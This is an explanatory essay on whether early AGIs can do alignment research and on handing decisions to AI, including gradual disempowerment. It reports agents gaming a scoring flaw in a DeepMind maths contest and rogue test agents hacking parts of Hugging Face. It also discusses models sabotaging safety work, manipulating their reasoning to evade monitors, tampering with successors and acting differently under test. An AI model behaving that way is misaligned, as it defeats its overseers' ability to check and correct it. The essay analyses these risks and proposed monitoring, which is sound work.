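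## Can the first AGIs help make later ones safe?

The company that builds the first AGI could assign some of its AI systems to research how to align the next model. If they succeed, that model can help align the one after it, and so on up to superintelligence. The leading companies plan to do something like this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to take a growing part in their safety work. The worry is that the AI systems doing this work may themselves be misaligned.

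### From Superalignment to crunch time

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted in Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*). The team planned to then use vast amounts of computing power to run many such researchers. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. In May 2024, less than a year after the team started, both leaders left and OpenAI closed it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

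The closure is poor evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because the models of 2023 were too weak to test that. It is better evidence of how long a promise of computing power lasts when other projects need the same chips.

Cotra's version of the plan is for "crunch time", which begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of the research at the leading company. She thinks that, by default, a superintelligence that nobody can control might follow about twelve months later. At first the AI systems would be excellent researchers but not yet very dangerous, and she wants society to move as many of them as it can from building better AI to protecting people from it. She argues that this is less reckless than it may sound, because people have often used general-purpose technologies against the problems those technologies created. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, for example,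 but the police have cars too.

The plan only works if AI becomes really useful for safety research before it becomes uncontrollable, people notice that this is happening, and the gap lasts at least six months or so without a drastic slowdown. If AI went from general competence to superintelligence within weeks, nobody would have time to respond. The plan could also fail if an AI were brilliant at improving AI but bad at everything else, including safety research. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, objected that such a narrow system couldn't take over anything. She answered that it could still stumble on a design that quickly became superintelligent, after months in which everyone knew what was coming but had no useful help.

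So far, AI's abilities have arrived in a more favorable order than that. Cotra says her friends who get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers, because much of their work is the same coding and experiments as capabilities research. She expects AI to be worse at philosophy, negotiation and policy design, which are further from what companies train it to do.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the plan as a race between two feedback loops. The capabilities loop could cause an intelligence explosion. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely helps them handle the next level of capability. This AI might find ways to build stronger systems safely, measure the risks more accurately, or help people hold back when the risks are too high. People stay in control as long as the safety loop either outpaces the capabilities loop or restrains it.

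The safety loop depends on the capabilities loop. A better model is automatically a better capabilities researcher, but a better alignment method doesn't necessarily make the next one easier to find. It helps by letting people use a stronger model, which capabilities research has to supply. The safety loop therefore stalls when capabilities stop growing, as Carlsmith himself notes, and it never starts unless somebody assigns AI researchers to safety work.

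Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety but has no workable way to overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions widen the range, so a system that is safe to use at a company with excellent computer security might be dangerous at a careless one.

If politicians will tolerate only a limited amount of delay, there is a case for using it in the sweet spot, because an earlier pause would mostly give time for human research and a later one would leave people working with systems that could take over. But Carlsmith doubts that the amount of delay is fixed. Governments that had slowed AI before would have some practice at it, and people have good reason to distrust a developer who promises to race ahead and stop just before the danger point.

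He calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could overpower people and they depend on it choosing not to. AI can still help with safety in this zone, but only if earlier work has given people good reason to trust its motives.

There may be no sweet spot, because the abilities AI needs to solve alignment might also be enough for a takeover. Or AI might pass through the sweet spot in weeks. MIRI's leaders, as Carlsmith understands them, think AI will be useless or unsafe for this purpose until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. In early 2024, they thought this progress would first require people with enhanced intelligence. Carlsmith thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI's help on present evidence. His view seems right while the systems are still weak enough to contain, since a failed attempt then wastes little more than computing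 power, but it becomes less convincing as they get stronger.

Carlsmith himself lists three fundamental objections: people may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, AI may sabotage safety work specifically, and any AI good enough to do the work may already be able to take over. The evidence from 2026 bears mostly on the first.

### Which work can people check?

Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. In a 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he suggested automating this research first and using the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate.

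Some safety work is quick to check. A programmer can run the same attack on a piece of software before and after an AI has patched it. Researchers can use a benchmark to count how often a model flatters its users or complies with a forbidden request. Other work has no quick test. Suppose an AI proposes a training method and predicts that the resulting systems will stay honest even when they are able to take over. Nobody can safely test that prediction. Or suppose it writes fifty pages on what it would mean for a machine to care about people's interests. Experts could find some of the mistakes, but they might be persuaded by the worst ones.

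AI already helps a lot with tasks whose results can be tested. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster, so their results could be compared by timing the program. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Unfortunately, faster training helps capabilities research at least as much as it helps safety.

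In another experiment, AI did alignment research largely by itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery and compliance with "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Each AI researcher worked on one failure in a loop:

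1. It searched the literature and proposed a training method.
2. It trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
3. It measured the result on several safety benchmarks and tried to improve its method.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and left the models' general abilities largely intact. They also worked on a benchmark that the AI had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the AI's best. Giving the AI human ideas to start from did not help.

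This is the best evidence so far that the plan can work for one kind of problem. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks could already measure, which they contrast with harder tasks such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. A model that scores better on a deception benchmark may have become more honest or just better at recognising tests. The extra conversations make the second explanation less likely, though they were tests too. The step up to the larger models was also small compared with the step from AGI to superintelligence.

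Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment that came closer to the hard problem of supervising AI cleverer than people. In it, Claude looked for ways to use weak models as teachers for stronger ones. Researchers can score such an experiment because they know the right answers even when the weak teacher doesn't, but nobody would know them when supervising a real superintelligence.

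Epoch AI has tested how well AI does research when it has no score to aim at. It gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project, designing a graphic or drafting a short article, and people graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of employees. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

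A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, although two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

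If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month, so these weaknesses may not last, but for now they matter a great deal. The AI researchers that beat 28 people at fixing known failures were trying to raise a measurable score. Epoch's tasks instead required judgment about what a good answer would look like, as does much of alignment research. The AIs' preference for their own work is a particular problem because a company with a hundred thousand AI researchers would need AI to review most of what they produce.

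Even a good test can let cheating through. Google DeepMind ran a simulated conference in which 100 AI agents tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026), the agents solved 37 honestly in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the scoring, the trick spread through a shared library, and within half an hour they had claimed credit for the remaining 34. Sixty-two agents never noticed the flaw, nine exploited it from the start, and five refused at first but joined in, at least one of them after seeing that nobody was punishing the others.

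The other 24 agents objected, although nobody had asked them to monitor the conference. They audited the library, warned their colleagues and complained to the organisers through a channel that nobody read until the run was over. Under the rules, each problem went to whoever submitted first, which made matters worse because honest agents ran out of problems while they were still thinking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, compares the episode to a flash crash.

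Computer-checked mathematics is some of the easiest research to verify, yet a flaw in how the work was scored still ruined half the results. A company that left its AI agents to research alignment overnight could find a similar library of false solutions in the morning, and it would have fewer ways to recognise them. The 24 objectors are good news, but they help only if the company reads their complaints. The DeepMind researchers don't think fixing each flaw as it turns up will be enough, because agents that cheat can find new ones faster. They would rather give the agents rules, graduated penalties and a say in making the rules, as some communities do to manage shared fisheries and pastures.

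Agents that cheat for a higher score are careless about their users' aims, but they aren't necessarily trying to make alignment research fail. A misaligned system with longer-term goals might be. It could do excellent work on capabilities and subtly poor work on safety, and its average performance would look fine. Staff could try to detect this by mixing in safety problems they have already solved and comparing the system's results with those on equally hard capabilities problems. That would catch crude sabotage, but perhaps not sabotage by a system that could tell the test problems from the unsolved ones.

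Cotra thinks a system that wanted to take over would have reason to do bad work on defences against pandemics as well as on alignment. It would also have reason to do bad work on tools that help people think clearly, since these might lead people to discover its aims. She is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems they don't fully trust. But checking everything would slow the work down, and checking too little would give the AI an opportunity to take over, so the plan depends on finding ways to check that take less effort. Giving AI the authority to make decisions requires far more trust than using its labour.

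### Byrnes's case against leaving it late

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues against waiting for AGI on the grounds that it will do most of the alignment research. He uses "endgame safety" to mean work done when powerful AGI is about to exist or already does. Some work has to wait until then, since nobody can look for bugs in code that hasn't been written. But Byrnes rejects two conclusions that people draw from this.

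One argument is that developers should hurry towards the endgame so that the important work can begin. Byrnes compares this to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some number of years, because without the rush they could use those years to prepare and do the same endgame work later.

Researchers will know more in the endgame, which is the other argument for saving their resources until then. But they will also be in a great hurry, since someone less careful may be close behind. Most work doesn't go ten times as fast with ten times as many people, and new concepts can take years to develop and more years to be generally accepted. Early safety results can influence what kind of AGI people build, but if a result shows late on that the whole approach is wrong, there may be no time to start again. A hurried team might also see a failure without knowing how to fix it. If it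 tried to train a system not to deceive, for example, it might only make the system better at not being caught.

AI weakens the argument about numbers, because a company can run its AI researchers faster as well as run more of them. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person gets through a year of reasoning in about five weeks. But the people who have to trust its conclusions can't read any faster, and Epoch's results suggest that current models are weakest at the judgment that conceptual research needs.

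Byrnes credits Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah with a more sensible case for starting soon. If AGI arrives while computing power is still scarce, progress afterwards should be slower, leaving more time for the endgame. Byrnes answers that nobody can predict which shortages will hold AI back, and that the world probably already has enough computing power for a fast takeoff. OpenAI's chip shortage in August 2026 counts against his answer, at least for current methods. It is weaker evidence if AGI needs important new insights, as Byrnes expected in 2023.

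A reader replied to Byrnes that waiting could shrink the share of automated research that goes to safety. In early 2023 perhaps three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety, so about a third of automated research might have gone to safety if the endgame had begun then. If five more companies caught up over the next two years, the share might fall to an eighth. This is a real drawback of waiting, but the calculation assumes that a company that cares about safety will assign its AI researchers to safety when rivals are close, and the history of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests otherwise.

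The value of today's alignment work also depends on how it combines with what AI does later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. Suppose people do 1,000 researcher-years of alignment work before crunch time and AI then does 100,000. Doing 10% more human work would raise the total by about 0.1% if the two add up, but by 10% if AI multiplies whatever people have achieved.

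A person's fix for flattery in one model mostly adds to the total progress on safety, and AI can already find better fixes. A good test for a failure that nobody can yet measure is more like a multiplier, because thousands of AI researchers could then use it to measure their progress on that failure. So people who want to help before crunch time should probably spend more of their effort building tests, and finding out how an AI might cheat on them, than devising more fixes for failures that already have benchmarks.

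### What a three-month lead buys

Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, it will most likely be because companies don't carry it out. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. Competitors would put it under enormous pressure, and when she gave the interview, none of the companies had committed to a figure. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* makes a similar complaint and contrasts giving safety 0.1% of a company's computing power with giving it 25%.

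A simple example shows how much the share matters. Suppose the leading company can run 100,000 AI researchers and would reach superintelligence in 12 months if they all worked on capabilities. Its closest rival is three months behind, does no alignment work and will arrive in 15 months. Suppose too that capabilities research slows in proportion to the computing power taken away from it. If the leader gives alignment a share s, then:

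arrival time = 12 ÷ (1−s) months

alignment work by then = 100,000 × s ÷ (1−s) researcher-years

| Share for alignment | Leader arrives after | Alignment work by then (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 months and 9 hours | 100 |
| 1% | 12 months and 4 days | 1,010 |
| 10% | 13.3 months | 11,100 |
| 20% | 15 months | 25,000 |
| 25% | 16 months | 33,300 |

If the leader gives alignment 20% of its computing power, it loses its entire lead, and at 25% the rival gets there a month before it does. Competition could therefore explain why a company refuses to give alignment a quarter of its computing power, but not why it would give only a thousandth, since going from 100 researchers to 1,000 delays the leader by just over three days.

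The example probably exaggerates how much alignment work would slow the leader. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75, which allows for duplicated effort, the leader could devote about 26% of its effort to alignment and still tie. The example also leaves out growth in the number and quality of AI researchers, which would make each month of delay more valuable near the end.

Instead of giving alignment 20% throughout, the leader could work only on capabilities until just before the last step, then spend three months only on alignment. It would get the same 25,000 researcher-years from better researchers, but in a fifth of the time. Byrnes's argument that some ideas need years favours the longer period, while Carlsmith's favours waiting for the sweet spot. Cotra wants companies to raise the share steadily, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. She also wants them to publish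 how much human and AI labour goes to safety, so that outsiders can see whether the share is rising. Outsiders would also need to agree on what to count as safety work, since training that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it sell better.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that every developer has its own limit to what it can build safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. The leader's 25,000 researcher-years protect people from the rival's system only if the rival adopts the results, or if the results help someone stop that system or defend against it.

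### Forecasts, deals and defences

AI could also help people manage the transition in ways that have little to do with training models. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) that people should speed up development of the most useful tools instead of waiting for the market to produce them. They mean tools for reasoning, coordination and dealing with particular dangers. Carlsmith and Cotra suggest many of the same uses.

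**Forecasting** is the easiest of these to check. If an AI gives an event a probability p, people can later score the forecast as (p − 1)² if the event happened and p² if it didn't, where lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Scoring thousands of forecasts would provide a good training signal and a public record of how far to trust the system. The record would be less informative about the questions that matter most here, such as whether the next model will try to escape from its developers. That question has few precedents, and a company would want the answer before it trained the model.

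**Negotiation** could improve because AI can search through far more possible deals than diplomats can. Each side could privately tell an AI what it wants most and what it would give up, and the AI could look for an agreement that both prefer to a race. Cotra thinks this might help with problems such as dividing resources in space, where the possible compromises are complicated. Success is hard to measure, though, because a treaty that pleases everybody at signing may fail ten years later. A side that suspected the AI of favouring its opponent would also have good reason not to reveal what it would give up.

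**Verification** would help such deals last. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help develop inspections that protect privacy and devices that monitor chips. An AI inspector might read all of a company's training records, report only whether the company had broken the agreed limits, and then delete what it had read. A human inspector would still remember any trade secrets. But to trust the AI inspector, both sides would need a way to check that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty.

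**Defence** is the most developed idea. An AI that can find weaknesses in power grids and weapons systems can also help to repair them, if defenders get to use it first and can install the repairs in time. With enough AI labour, programmers might be able to prove that much of the world's important code is secure. That would make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself out of a company or steal computing power, which would widen Carlsmith's sweet spot.

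Cotra worries that several of these tools will lag behind because the companies train their models hardest for coding and AI research. Once crunch time begins, she would use AI's skill at AI research to develop the missing abilities, for instance by training a model specifically for biodefence. She also wants charitable funders to prepare to buy AI labour on a large scale. More than 80% of her grant money at the funder Open Philanthropy went on people's salaries, and she thinks that in a few years most of it may need to go on computing power to run AI researchers.

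Money and intelligence won't remove every delay. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs the perfect device against a biological weapon and tells people to make ten billion of them, but is bad at running the factories. Cotra would therefore start slow physical work, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, well before crunch time.

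## Which decisions should people hand over to AI?

How much AI a company uses does not determine how many decisions it leaves to AI. A company could use 100,000 AI researchers and still make every important decision itself. Arguments about "handing over" to AI often conflate four arrangements: using AI's labour, taking its advice, delegating decisions that people can take back, and handoff, which gives AI authority that people cannot or will not take back. The training run of a large model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, shows how they differ.

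| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Writes the monitoring code and restarts crashed machines according to fixed rules | Make every decision that matters |
| Advice | Recommends smaller training steps because the loss has jumped | Read the reasons and decide |
| Reversible delegation | Changes the settings and stops or restarts the run by itself, within a budget | Review its choices, overrule it and take the job back if necessary |
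| Handoff | Decides what to train, why, and on how many chips, including its own successor | Live with the result |

The 79% success rate of OpenAI's agents at monitoring training runs measures labour. An agent could score 100% without having permission to change anything.

The boundaries are easy to cross by accident. Advice turns into delegation when a manager has approved 500 recommendations and stops reading them. Delegation turns into handoff when nobody left at the company knows how to manage a run, or when taking the job back would cost too much. Delegation stays reversible only if people notice when something is wrong, have someone who can do the work instead, and are willing to pay for the switch.

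How much power an AI gains from being handed a decision depends as much on what the decision is about as on whether people can check or overrule it. An AI that only sets the size of training steps has little power, even if nobody checks its choices. Choosing what its successor will value would give it a great deal of power, even if a person could formally overrule the choice, because retraining the successor may not work.

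Some definitions are broader. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, uses the word whenever people give AI "significant decision-making power", even if they can take that power back. A broad definition helps people spot the process early, but it also makes it easy to accuse someone who favours self-driving cars of wanting AI to govern people.

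### The case for eventual handoff

Arguments for handing decisions to AI often start with self-driving cars. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report that relies partly on unnamed sources, describes the argument that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same logic, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical.

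The argument works for cars because people can count crashes. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. American drivers kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles. With no other evidence, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its self-driving cars do better, and 30,000 cars could drive that far in a year. The evidence from cars therefore supports delegating decisions that come up often and have quick, clear results, but it is little help in judging whether to delegate rare ones. Letting an AI decide how to govern the Solar System can't be tested over many trials, because a civilisation would hand over its direction at most once.

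A second argument for handing decisions to AI is that people who refuse will lose to people who accept. A general who personally approves every shot may lose to one whose drones fire on their own. Mills reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon makes the argument more generally in a post quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The post says that betting on the machines has been "the single most important predictor of success" for any organisation in recent decades, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever they set out to do.

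This argument gives more reason to think handoff will happen than to think it should. If every competitor would prefer people to stay in charge, and each hands over decisions only because the others might, then they have a reason to make and enforce an agreement not to.

Both arguments support delegation only while the AI performs well, and neither explains why people should give up the power to take a decision back. The best reason to give it up is that a dictator could seize that power and use it to redirect the AI. If an AI were firmly committed to a fair constitution, and no person could change that commitment, it would protect everyone against a coup by its owners.

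Scott Alexander has made perhaps the boldest case for handing decisions to AI. In a passage quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he writes that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Ruxandra Teslo, who allows that she may have misunderstood which version of handover he favours, asks how anyone could determine that an AI was fully aligned. Alexander's argument depends almost entirely on that condition. If people could meet it, much, but not all, of the case against handover would disappear.

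### The case against

People may value governing themselves even when they do it badly. In a post on X quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei says that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compares AI rule to autocracy. A dictator might build railways faster than a parliament, but most democrats would not accept a dictator for that reason, and he thinks the same argument applies to government by AI.

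Democracies already let courts and central banks make decisions that voters can't easily overturn. This is a precedent for reversible delegation to AI, even of very important decisions, but not for handoff, because a legislature can usually change a central bank's mandate and voters can replace the legislature.

Permanence also strengthens the case for testing the AI longer before a handoff. Suppose a successful handoff would bring a thousand excellent years, and waiting ten years to test the AI further would lose ten of them, or 1% of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if the extra testing raised the chance of success from 90% to 91%. The example understates the case for waiting, since it treats the ten years under human government as worthless. But it also leaves out rivals who won't wait, and people who would die of diseases that the AI could have cured. Reversible delegation could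 save many of those patients, because a hospital can use an AI's discoveries without permanently giving up control of its drug research.

The most immediate objection is that nobody can yet verify that an advanced AI deserves this much trust. A common way to check is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, in his September essay, called the reliability of this method "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

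Testing a finished model can also miss problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor, long before outsiders test it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in July hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

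Verification may improve, and this objection would then get weaker. The objection from self-government would not.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen, starting from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Votes, consumer choice and public opinion keep institutions in line, but they are backed by a cruder power to refuse cooperation. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to shoot and taxpayers can leave. If AI can do what those people do, institutions no longer depend on them.

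Companies need workers and pay them wages. Workers spend those wages, so companies also produce what workers want. If AI does most of the work, a growing share of income goes to the AI's owners, or to AI-run businesses that reinvest it. Companies then build more chips and power stations, and make fewer of the things that ordinary people would have bought.

People have always written their culture's stories, sermons and political slogans, and chosen which ones to pass on. Ideas that badly harmed their believers tended to die out with them. AI could come to produce most of this material and select what people see. Ideas would then spread because they suited the systems that distributed them, whether or not they were good for people.

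Rulers have had to bargain with the people who paid taxes and served in the army. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. Money from AI companies could have the same effect on many more governments, and AI police and officials would also remove the need for human cooperation.

Changes in one area make changes in the others harder to resist. AI-run companies could pay for lobbying, lobbyists could weaken the laws that protect workers, and AI-made media could persuade voters that all this was normal. This could happen while elections continued. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a related fear that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

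How quickly this could happen depends on how much better organisations perform without people. Suppose companies that keep people in charge begin with 90% of the economy and grow by 5% a year, while autonomous companies begin with 10% and grow by 10%. After 20 years, the human-run companies still have 78%. If the autonomous companies grow by 25% a year instead, the human-run share falls to 22%. In both cases the human-run companies keep growing, so their managers might not notice anything wrong.

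*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests a reason why governments would not correct the trend. Each visible crisis draws money and experts away from long-term work. Officials rely on AI to respond faster, so they get less practice making decisions and eventually lack the skill to challenge its recommendations. Below some level of skill, rebuilding it takes more resources than any office under pressure will commit. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions fall below that level in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can formally contest decisions and institutions reserve some attention for high-impact problems. Because these figures come from a simulation, they illustrate the idea but don't show that it is true. The loss of skill itself is easy to believe, because pilots who rely on autopilot also need practice flying by hand.

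Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects that this has happened more slowly than predicted. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, he said that believers in disempowerment, if told about today's systems five or ten years earlier, would probably have expected much higher unemployment. He has a point about the forecasts. But AI may make workers more valuable when it can do half of their job and unnecessary once it can do all of it, so low unemployment so far doesn't rule out a rapid change later. Ball concedes that if autonomous companies begin to outcompete human ones, much of liberal political theory may have to be abandoned.

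Another objection is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners live on savings and the state, and they have plenty of influence in most democracies. If everyone owned shares in the AI economy, they might all live like comfortable pensioners. However, pensioners rely on courts and governments that still need human taxpayers and staff. Many people also own no shares, so the objection works best as an argument for spreading ownership early, while workers still have the power to demand it.

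The hardest objection for Kulveit and colleagues to answer is that aligned AI would help people notice gradual disempowerment and stop it. One answer is that knowing about a collective problem doesn't solve it. Every fisherman may know that the fish are running out and still go fishing, because staying at home would leave more for the others. But AI advisers could help people negotiate an agreement, as Cotra and Carlsmith hope. Good alignment therefore makes gradual disempowerment less likely, although people would still have to reach the agreement and enforce it.

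Governments could test the theory by tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how often officials reject an AI's recommendation. If all three fell for years while AI spread, Kulveit and colleagues would have a strong case. Ball would have a strong case if they stayed level even after AI could do most jobs.

### Who wants a handoff?

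In November 2026 this question moved from specialist blogs into the national press. Teslo's essay, published on 11 November, opens with a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. He told her that he would not prefer permanent rule by AI, but that he could not "see any other option for where humanity will go" once superintelligence existed. Teslo uses the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI. She doesn't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most people would get the chance to consent.

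A week later, OpenAI published Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on its website. The essay was adapted from the Harvard lecture and marked as his own opinion, not necessarily the company's. He uses "silent consensus" to mean a widespread belief in the AI industry that machines will take over running companies and governments. According to the Crimson's report on the lecture, he thinks people share this belief because the takeover seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Ball says he despises this consensus. Teslo's source fits his description well.

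In the Axios report on 25 November, Mills wrote that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems, and that some employees had come to agree that people should in many cases hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

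Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI. He said he opposes AI governing society but often welcomes AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would still slow or stop some automation that threatened jobs. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while selling products that automate just as much. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

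In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo wrote that she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before her essay, so the estimate is probably closer to an impression than a survey.

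The remarks by Amodei that Axios collected vary in how much control they would give AI. He told *The New York Times* in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", which describes delegation, since people could still take the job back. In a 2024 essay he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. That is much closer to handoff, although he presented it as one possibility. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mowshowitz compared the denial with Amodei's earlier public statements and thinks it matches them.

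On this evidence, Amodei's denial is credible as a statement of what he wants, but weaker as an assurance about where Anthropic's plans lead, because a company can reach a handoff through a series of delegations that it defends one at a time. Its rivals could do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November, and Alexandr Wang of Meta also rejected handing society over to AI, but both companies are building systems that do more with less supervision. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build AGI. If he is right, democratic control should have covered the decision to build AGI as well as the finished product.

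### Is there an alternative?

Two prominent researchers have argued for continued human control. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, has disavowed the silent consensus, and that the computer scientist Boaz Barak has gone further and sketched how people could stay in charge. They would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned systems never became powerful enough, relative to the defences, to endanger the world.

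Suppose, for illustration, that the defences can cope with an attacker four times as capable as the best misaligned AI. If attackers double in capability every six months and the defences every nine, the margin is gone after three years. If both double every nine months, it never shrinks. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks that the world is on the first kind of path and that his approach would need a cap on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to design or enforce.

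Mowshowitz's bleak conclusion, which he calls "The Plan is No Plan", is that every alternative to handoff he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or so unstable that it would collapse. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handoff, but they have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will work it out later.

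Mowshowitz's criticism is hard to answer when it is applied to plans for a world full of superintelligences. A human supervisor who can't follow the reasoning, work at the same speed or realistically say no has very little control, whatever the law says. But his exception is more important than it sounds. While systems are still near human level, people don't have to choose between handing work over for good and never handing it over, since they can often check the work and still take it back. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to the intelligence of superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up. In effect, they would keep control by not building systems that people can't control, at least for a time. They thereby concede much of Mowshowitz's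 argument, and the problem becomes how to agree on the limits and enforce them.

### Conditions that people can test

The most specific conditions come from Apollo. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things that a developer should be able to show before it continues to build more advanced AI. They are also sensible minimum conditions for delegating anything important to a model:

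1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried while working inside the company.
4. If it reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Inspectors can examine all four today, with varying success. For the first, they need to see the training exercises and how the company scored them. The second is easy to start testing but hard to settle, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. For the third, inspectors need complete records of what the model did, and even then they will find only the attempts they know how to recognise. Developers can test the fourth by training a model to plot against them and checking whether the monitors notice, though a monitor that catches a planted plot might miss a subtler one.

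A trial is already under way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI investigating these questions, with the right to explain publicly the limits on their work. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. Evaluators would be unable to certify a model for a handoff without first establishing whether it is safe to supervise.

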